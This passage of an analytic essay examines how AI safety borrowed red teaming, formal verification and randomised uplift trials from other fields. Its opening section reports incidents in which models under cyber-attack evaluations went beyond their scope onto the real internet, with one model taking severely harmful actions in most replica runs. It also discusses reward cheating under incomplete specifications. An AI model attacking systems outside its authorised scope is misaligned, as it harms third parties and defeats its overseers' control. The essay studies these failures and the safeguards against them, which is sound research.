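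The test required the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. Rules of engagement are as relevant here as in red teaming because the models play the attacker, though many people would call this a capability test instead. The models were told they had no internet access, and their instructions set no limits on where they could look. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

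A month later, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent months strengthening its internal security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside testers to follow rules that a security red team would recognise:

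- Every prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope.
- Testers must check before each evaluation that the environment is properly isolated.
- A monitor that knows the scope must watch each run and end it if the model goes outside.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. None of the four prompts had stated which systems were in scope. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents known at the time, since its review began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

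There is therefore good evidence that a safeguard went missing. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly stated the scope. When it reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic and Irregular may well have had a written agreement about scope, but the models received no such limits.

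Clear limits may not have been enough. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it more obvious that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then built simulated exercises, including one that could be solved only by leaving the stated scope. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to go out of scope. In a replica of one incident, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it now considers the models' behaviour a serious part of the problem.

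A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows why isolation can't be the only safeguard. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took several unauthorised actions.

Human red teamers can lose their jobs or face prosecution if they break the rules of engagement, for example by attacking the wrong company. Models don't face these penalties, so developers have to rely heavily on isolation and monitoring to keep them within the rules. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident include confining what its models can do, improving monitoring and centralising its response to incidents.

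The safeguard may have gone missing because AI red teaming developed around chatbots. A chatbot that only writes text can't break into another company's computers during a test, so testers had little need to define which computers were off limits. By the time models could act on networks and testers needed those limits, many people had learned red teaming without them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't excuse the omission, because people who design cybersecurity tests have good reason to know about such limits.

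### Answers to the six questions

1. Expectations rose before most comparisons with a baseline. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories in which 98% of respondents wanted external red teams to test powerful models before deployment. The enthusiasm had some basis, since red teams in all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Wanting a red team to look for problems was therefore reasonable. Treating a clean result as assurance was overvaluation, because nobody had measured how many problems such exercises overlook.

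2. There was criticism but no clear fall. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's team acknowledged scepticism about how well current red teaming works, yet still described it as a central practice. The method may have avoided a trough because it almost always finds something. A sparse autoencoder can visibly lose to a linear probe, but a red team that finds ten problems looks successful even if it missed a hundred.

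3. There was no drop in use to recover from, and the job grew broader instead of narrower. By July 2026 the Gartner analysts Schmidt and Xu (2026), in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, were writing about a new baseline for AI vendors' red teaming. This is good evidence of absorption, and it counts against the hype cycle as a general rule. It is not evidence that the method gives reliable assurance.

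4. Security specialists took part early, through events such as DEF CON, but the literature suggests that the two communities then worked mostly apart. Something does flow back, since security red teams can use AI to plan and automate attacks. That is a benefit of AI in general more than of AI red teaming.

5. The term itself carried much of the exchange, along with examples of harmful outputs and published collections of attacks. As a boundary object it brought people together without making them agree on what a test should cover.

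6. The practice of attacking a system to find its flaws came across more easily than the rules around it. Written scope, checks before a test and live monitoring became requirements for Anthropic's outside testers only after models had reached real organisations, which fits the hype cycle's prediction that safeguards return after failures. The trading zone model does less well here, because Anthropic was working with an outside company that specialised in building such tests, and the models still received no scope.

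## Formal verification, from software and hardware engineering

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification for every permitted input. The proof covers even inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a red team can report only on the attacks it tried. Engineers have long used such proofs for software and hardware whose failure would be expensive or dangerous. Some AI safety researchers hope to extend them to the effects of AI systems on the world, and the British research agency ARIA has backed this work with a £59 million programme. ARIA has published its plans and its changes of direction, so we can compare its hopes with what happened.

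### A proof about a very small system

Suppose a system takes two numbers, a and b, and its output is

y = 2 × the positive part of (a − b),

where the positive part of a negative number is zero. A unit in a neural network does much the same calculation. The specification permits values of a between 0.9 and 1.1 and values of b between 0.4 and 0.6, and it requires y to stay below 1.5.

The smallest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so y is twice the difference and lies between 0.6 and 1.4. This proves that y stays below 1.5 for infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

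The proof holds only for the permitted inputs. If a faulty sensor reported a as 1.3 while b was 0.4, y would be 1.8. The proof also doesn't show that staying below 1.5 is safe. If y is a drug dose and doses above 1.2 harm patients, the system can meet its specification and still hurt someone, and only a study of patients could reveal the mistake.

Large networks are much harder to verify than small ones. One quick method tracks only the range of each number. If the range of a is 0.2 wide, this method calculates that a − a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. Over many layers, such errors can add up until the bounds are useless. An exact method can avoid them by considering separately the cases where each unit's output is positive and where it is zero, but 20 units have about a million combinations of these cases.

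Engineers have nevertheless verified some important software. In her 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, ARIA's programme director, describes HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by red teams, even on a helicopter with people on board. The main obstacle was the work of writing proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the system.

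### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to verify what an AI system does in the world as well as what it outputs. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

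A specification needs a world model to refer to outcomes such as injured patients or power cuts. Without one, it can only restrict outputs, for example by requiring that y stay below 1.5. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), ARIA's original case for its programme, gives the example of requiring a probability below 1 in 10,000 that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

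Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | A model that provably follows from the laws of physics (4) |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system (2) | Hand-written formal rules covering safety comprehensively (6) |
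| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

Automated red teaming reaches only level 4 on the verifier scale, and they think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. A powerful, untrusted model can do the hard work of searching for a proof, which a small program can then easily check. The checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it thoroughly.

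Dalrymple describes a design that applies this idea while a system is running. Before each action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The system starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and every approved action leads to another such state, so the backup can always recover. This conclusion is only as reliable as the model that predicts what each action will do.

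### Whether a proof holds in the world

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that a proof about a model of the world need not hold in the world itself. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so eliminating software failures would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

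Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose an AI system adjusts a power grid once a minute for a week, which is 10,080 steps. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90%. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The formula is correct, but the proof doesn't supply ε. Engineers have to estimate it from experience, which may not cover the unusual conditions in which the model is most likely to be wrong.

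Their second reply is that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. However, an attacker can succeed with far less knowledge than a safety proof requires, because the attacker needs just one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

The third reply is better. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models, but the result is better described as an argument with explicit assumptions than as "guaranteed". A safety case also opens its assumptions to challenge, without requiring all of them in mathematical form.

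Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also says that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid the size problem by verifying each output instead of the weights, but they then depend even more on the world model.

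Both critics use DNA synthesis as an example of overreach. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. One reader replied that the proposal was only for machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Each is right about part of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes such machines but also a system that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. A machine can check a sequence against a list, but nobody knows how to prove that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless.

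The specification can fail even if the world model is accurate. People can't fully define "harm", so they use a measurable substitute, and a capable system may satisfy the substitute while causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety require people to define what they want, and that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For instance, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Specifying the whole system works well for cars but much less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

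### What ARIA set out to prove

In 2024 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, argued that evaluations and red teaming could never cover all the conditions an AI system would meet. He wrote that researchers had put little effort into quantitative guarantees because most people thought them impossible or impractical. He proposed a "gatekeeper", a process in which advanced AI would help experts build a world model, train a controller that was easy to verify, and search for a proof that the controller was safe. Nobody would deploy the controller until the proof had been checked.

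The programme was to end by demonstrating a verified system in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The system had to perform better than existing operations and be more robust. In the longer term, Dalrymple hoped governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. He thought they might if reaching safety this way took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

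He organised the work around three sceptical claims that it was supposed to refute.

| Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training build models and specifications | Work continues, with more money and a wider scope |
| Training AI to meet such a specification wouldn't be competitive | A trained controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA has cancelled this part |
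| Nobody would use the result | An organisation running such a system in practice | ARIA has replaced most of this work with cybersecurity |

### How the programme changed

ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning work. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call*, this work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants would propose technical milestones, and the winner would settle them with ARIA.

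In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Several successive AI models had exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon appear anyway. He had also told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

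ARIA then dropped its planned competition for physical applications such as power grids. It said on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper makes more sense if powerful models are available only through controlled systems. Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now help society withstand attacks that use AI, starting with better software.

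Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified security software, and £2 million to £3 million for a red team to attack it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* gives the total as £20 million and says the teams will work in eight-week sprints. In early December 2026, ARIA was accepting further applications but had not announced the winners of the first round.

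### Evidence, expectations or a long shot

ARIA originally funded the approach without evidence that all of it worked together. Engineers had verified small controllers and important pieces of software, but nobody had used a frontier model to produce a verified controller for something as complex as a national grid. Dalrymple was open about this, and ARIA exists to fund work that is unlikely to happen otherwise.

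The programme was also meant to change expectations. Dalrymple wanted a "scientific consensus" that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical, and Ammann still hopes to change what researchers and regulators believe is achievable. Both planned to persuade people with demonstrations, which is a legitimate way to raise confidence. But the £59 million of public funding came years before any demonstration could, and an outsider could easily have taken it as a sign that experts expected success.

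ARIA therefore funded a long shot and stated its conditions for success, but the main text of Dalrymple's thesis gives no probability that the programme will succeed. If success would bring benefits of £2 billion, the programme would need about a 3% chance of success to be worth its £59 million. If ARIA deserved credit for only a tenth of those benefits, because other people would have done most of the work anyway, the chance would have to be about 30%. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether ARIA overvalued the method in 2024 or made a reasonable bet.

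The changes of direction followed evidence about the speed of AI progress. ARIA never found out whether a verified controller could beat an uncertified one, because it cancelled the work that would have compared them. Stopping was probably sensible if companies were about to develop the same capabilities at no cost to ARIA. But it left the second and third sceptical claims untested, so the decision is not evidence for or against the sceptics.

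### Cheaper proofs and the specification problem

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce software and proofs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can't review code at that speed, so automatic proofs have become more useful.

AI models also increasingly write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ammann recommends a 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that does formal mathematics at the level of student olympiads. A reader who trusts Lean can accept a checked proof without trusting the model, after confirming that the statement in Lean matches the claimed theorem.

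This progress seriously weakens the old objection that formal verification is too expensive for large systems. Formal verification also improves training, because a proof has to cover every input, while a program that passes a few tests may still fail on other inputs. ARIA expects this to make it harder for AI models to earn rewards by cheating.

Cheating is still possible, however, if the specification is incomplete. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The engineer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for giving safe medical advice.

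Making proofs easier to produce therefore has a limited effect on total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a program contains a serious error and an independent 10% chance that its specification omits something important. The chance of at least one problem is 19%. A perfect proof removes the first problem and leaves the second, so the chance falls to 10%. Making the proof a thousand times easier to produce doesn't reduce that chance further. Engineers could use the time they save to examine the specification, and part of ARIA's programme is developing tools that show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

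A mathematical theorem is an unusually favourable case for verification because it needs no world model. Security software comes next, since engineers can describe much of its environment exactly. In 2025, Dalrymple's preferred first project was a verified firewall, a program that controls which data can enter a network. Its specification could cover every message the firewall might receive, but not an employee who gives an attacker a password. ARIA's red team should help to find such gaps, because attackers aren't limited to what the specification covers.

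### Answers to the six questions

1. Expectations rose before any comparison with a baseline, at least among advocates. Tegmark and Omohundro called provably safe systems "the only path" to controllable advanced AI in the title of a paper. That was overvaluation, given that nobody had shown the method working on an advanced AI system in an open-ended setting. ARIA did plan a comparison with uncertified controllers, but then cancelled it. For verified security software, the natural baseline is ordinary software that has had equally expensive testing.

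2. ARIA's expectations for the original job fell in 2025 and 2026. The hype cycle predicts a fall, but it attributes the fall to disappointing results, and ARIA had hardly any results to be disappointed by. Expectations for verified software rose over the same period because AI was making proofs cheaper.

3. Support continued for a narrower job. ARIA began with a plan to verify what AI systems do in the world and now mainly uses AI to verify software, which is close to what the home discipline was already doing. The programme kept its £59 million throughout, so the narrowing happened without a trough in funding.

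4. Specialists from the home discipline took part from the beginning. Sanjit Seshia, who had already published principles for verifying AI systems, helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. The flow back is larger than in the other cases so far, since AI-written proofs could remove the discipline's main obstacle. This fits the trading zone model well, although early involvement didn't prevent ambitious claims.

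5. The three-part vocabulary of world model, specification and verifier carried much of the exchange. ARIA also tried to build a shared language on purpose. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a group of theorists whose task is to define a formal language that people, and later AI systems, can use to describe the world. ARIA funds six more teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to connect this work with society. Galison's pidgins grew out of exchanges that were already happening, whereas ARIA is designing the language first and hoping that the exchanges follow.

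6. The technical safeguards came across almost intact, because a proof without a specification or a trustworthy checker isn't a proof. The discipline's caution about what a proof covers was slower to arrive. Engineers who verified the Mars lander's software didn't call the landing guaranteed. ARIA's cybersecurity competition now requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they mean to prevent, and it pays a separate team to attack the result.

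## Randomised trials, from medicine

A randomised controlled trial is an experiment in which chance decides who receives a treatment. Medical researchers use trials to find out whether a drug works, and AI safety researchers use them to measure how much AI helps people with tasks such as dangerous biology or programming. Most of the methods AI safety has borrowed came with promises about what they could do, but researchers use trials mainly to check other people's claims. Trials also came with strict rules, so they can show whether a borrowed method is less overvalued when it keeps the safeguards of its original field.

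### Why medicine relies on trials

Suppose a doctor gives a new drug to ten patients and nine recover. They might have recovered anyway, or the doctor might have picked the strongest patients. A trial therefore includes a control group, which receives the usual treatment or a dummy pill. Assigning patients to the groups at random, as if by coin toss, stops doctors from choosing healthier patients for the drug. In large groups, it also roughly balances differences that nobody thought to measure.

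In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published an influential early randomised trial, which tested streptomycin for tuberculosis. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 in the control group. Trials have also overturned reasonable beliefs. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. A large trial found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

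Researchers can still mislead themselves by measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one apparent success. So before they see any results, they choose a primary endpoint, the one outcome that will decide whether the treatment worked. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register their trials publicly before enrolling patients, so that readers can compare the plan with the published paper.

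### The 2026 biology trial

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests, and researchers worried that the models could help amateurs make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using non-pathogenic materials. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

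The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial provides no evidence that the models helped people finish.

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. People with language models got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate reduction, to 2.62, a large increase. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

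Another result shows why the registered plan mattered. In one core task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5%. A team without a plan could have reported only the second comparison. But dropping out may depend on whether someone has AI, so excluding dropouts can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues had specified that the main analysis would include everyone.

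### What 76 people in each group can show

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people in each group, compared with about 76 in the trial. Hong and colleagues looked only for an improvement, and such a one-sided test would need about 250 people, still more than three times as many as they had.

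Based on pilot work, the researchers expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

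The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect.

Of the 77 novices, 4 succeeded, so the true success rate with mid-2025 models was probably below 13% under the trial's conditions. Biologists, biosecurity specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the work was harder for novices than experts had expected, but weak evidence about how much AI changed the novices' chances.

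### METR's trial of software developers

METR tested a very different claim, that AI makes programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers affected the result less than if half of them had used AI for every task and the other half for none.

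| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | |
| **Measured, early 2025** | **19% more** | 2% to 39% more |
| Measured later, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Measured later, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

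AI slowed the developers down, but they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. This is the best argument for using trials in this field, because a survey of the same people would have wrongly suggested that AI sped them up. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows down programmers in general. Two earlier experiments had found time savings of 56% and 21% on artificial programming tasks, and experienced developers may gain less from AI on code they already know well.

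METR began a larger version in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it announced that the results were unreliable and that it was changing the design (METR, 2026). Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment worse.

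Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for five of them but make no difference to the rest. AI would reduce her total time by 25%. If she keeps three of those five tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 14%. METR therefore thinks its later estimates are probably too low, but calls them "very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect has grown.

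The problem is hard to fix because each remedy creates a new one. If METR randomly chose which developers worked without AI, instead of which tasks were done without it, developers couldn't hold back individual tasks. But even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that everyone must attempt, and data from developers' ordinary work.

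### Slow trials, different people and rare successes

Trials are slow compared with AI development. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the biology trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models it tested were out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later reviewed participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

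Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests, which companies can repeat for every model. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once a company has published a model's weights, a trial that finds a danger six months later comes too late.

The participants may also differ from the people who would cause harm. Most in the biology trial were undergraduates, while a determined attacker might practise for longer and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model. Many participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, says that people who run these studies often complain of such underuse, and suggests training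 both groups. Hong and colleagues did give everyone four hours of training, and participants who used the models more were no more successful in the one task where this could be checked.

Results from one setting are also a poor guide to another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. Answering a question and carrying out an experiment are different skills, so this doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. Righetti agrees that trials should cover experts too, but says experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

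Small trials can also miss successes that are rare but important. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing something dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That increase would matter a lot if thousands of people tried, but a group of 77 people with AI would have a 46% chance (0.99^77) of producing no successes. Hong and colleagues measured how far people got, which helps because many more people complete the early steps than finish. But doing better on the early steps is useful evidence only if it makes finishing more likely.

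Romero-Severson and colleagues go further in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) and argue that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make no sense for these studies. They would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can explain a result, as the review of the participants' conversations did. But without a control group, nobody can tell whether people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. For example, the developers in METR's first trial could have described their work in detail and still been wrong about how much time they saved.

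### Did the controls prevent overvaluation?

If safeguards and specialists prevent overvaluation, claims about trials should be more modest than claims about the other borrowed methods, and the researchers' own claims mostly were. Hong and colleagues published their power calculation and said their trial shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case. METR said it no longer had confidence in its second experiment, even though the new results fitted what most people expected.

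Some of their wording still went too far. Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work, but a trial with 36% power can't rule out a substantial increase. By contrast, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's public summary, describes a "positive trend", although slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it. Righetti writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Lowering them was reasonable if they had expected many novices to succeed, but not if they thought the trial had shown that AI doesn't help.

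Other people's summaries were less careful. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that METR's second experiment left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects people who made the opposite mistake of treating the 18% gain as proven. An article from the technology publisher O’Reilly says METR concluded that controlled measurement is "nearly impossible", but METR proposed several ways to continue, including new experiments.

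The safeguards therefore seem to have restrained the people who ran the trials more than the people who cited them. Even the evidence that they restrained the people who ran the trials is weak, because researchers who choose a trial may already be more cautious than most. Researchers can also call an experiment a randomised study while leaving out some of the controls. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a significant benefit from AI in reproducing the results of 20 scientific papers, but the study had only five participants, all co-authors. They admit that their hopes could have affected the results, and they published detailed logs so that others could check.

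### Answers to the six questions

1. Expectations of trials didn't clearly run ahead of comparison with a baseline. The baseline for a trial is cheaper evidence, such as a survey or a written test. METR's first trial included a survey of the same developers and showed how misleading it would have been. Nobody yet knows how well the biology trial predicts what people could do outside it, so treating its result as a measure of real-world risk would be overvaluation.

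2. Confidence in one design fell in 2026, when METR found that developers wouldn't work without AI. The cause was unusual, since the experiment became harder to run partly because people valued the thing it was testing. There was no general collapse of confidence in trials.

3. Use of trials didn't drop, so there was no recovery. Researchers were still trying to standardise them in May 2026, when *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) set out 33 guidelines. One is to accept only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for new claims. That would raise the number needed to detect a doubling in the biology trial from about 320 to about 540 people in each group, which few AI safety teams could afford.

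4. Specialists took part from the start. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups in the biology trial, and virologists and biosecurity specialists advised on its design. Medicine has also changed its own rules because of AI. CONSORT, its standard checklist for reporting trials, gained 14 extra items in 2020 for trials of medical AI, although these came from medicine's own use of AI and not from AI safety.

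5. The shared vocabulary of control groups, endpoints and power is precise, and the registered plan gives different specialists one document to examine. "Uplift" is much less settled. According to the guidelines, RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance, the UK institute for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. Even so, trial results can bring people closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the trial's results, although they saw one another's forecasts too.

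6. Most of the scientific safeguards came across: random assignment, advance registration, ethical review and assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from. Some don't fit AI well. Nobody can give participants a dummy chatbot without their noticing, and the treatment itself changes when a company updates its model. The main thing missing is medicine's legal safeguard. A regulator can keep a drug off the market until its maker has completed trials, whereas AI companies, according to Righetti, typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

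## Why early confidence runs too high: prestige, novelty, funders and selection

In most of the six cases, people made strong claims for a borrowed method before anyone had compared it fairly with a simpler one. A method might gain undeserved credit from the prestige of its original field, its novelty, or funders who reward bold claims. Early confidence could also run too high without any bias, if the methods that attracted attention were the ones that got lucky in their first test. Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from psychology and studies of how science works, and very little comes from AI safety.

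### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations also included a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. People without training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found explanations more satisfying with the remark. The effect was especially strong for bad explanations, because the remark seemed to hide their faults. Neuroscientists did not share this preference.

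Later experiments confirmed the effect but changed its interpretation. In 2015, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience still made explanations more appealing, but adding a picture of a brain made no difference. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that readers of explanations in several other sciences also preferred those that mentioned a more fundamental science, even when the mention was irrelevant, so the effect isn't limited to neuroscience.

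In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson tested whether adding mathematics makes research seem better. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, after adding a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of them. The equation made no sense there, but readers tended to rate an abstract more highly when it was included, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

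In both experiments, people were impressed by material they weren't equipped to judge. AI researchers know a lot of mathematics, so equations alone should impress them less than a reference to neuroscience or nuclear engineering would. That makes prestige a doubtful explanation for the early confidence in influence functions, which came into the field as a formula. It is a more plausible explanation for safety cases, whose advocates pointed to the industries that already used them. But the participants in these experiments judged a few sentences in a few minutes, and researchers who spend months on a method have many more chances to notice that it doesn't work.

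### A global workspace in language models

A recent paper from Anthropic is a better test of prestige because its main term comes from a theory of consciousness, global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which holds very little at a time and sends its contents to all the other systems.

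In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a similar structure in Anthropic's Claude models. They found it with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens calculates

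word scores = W J h,

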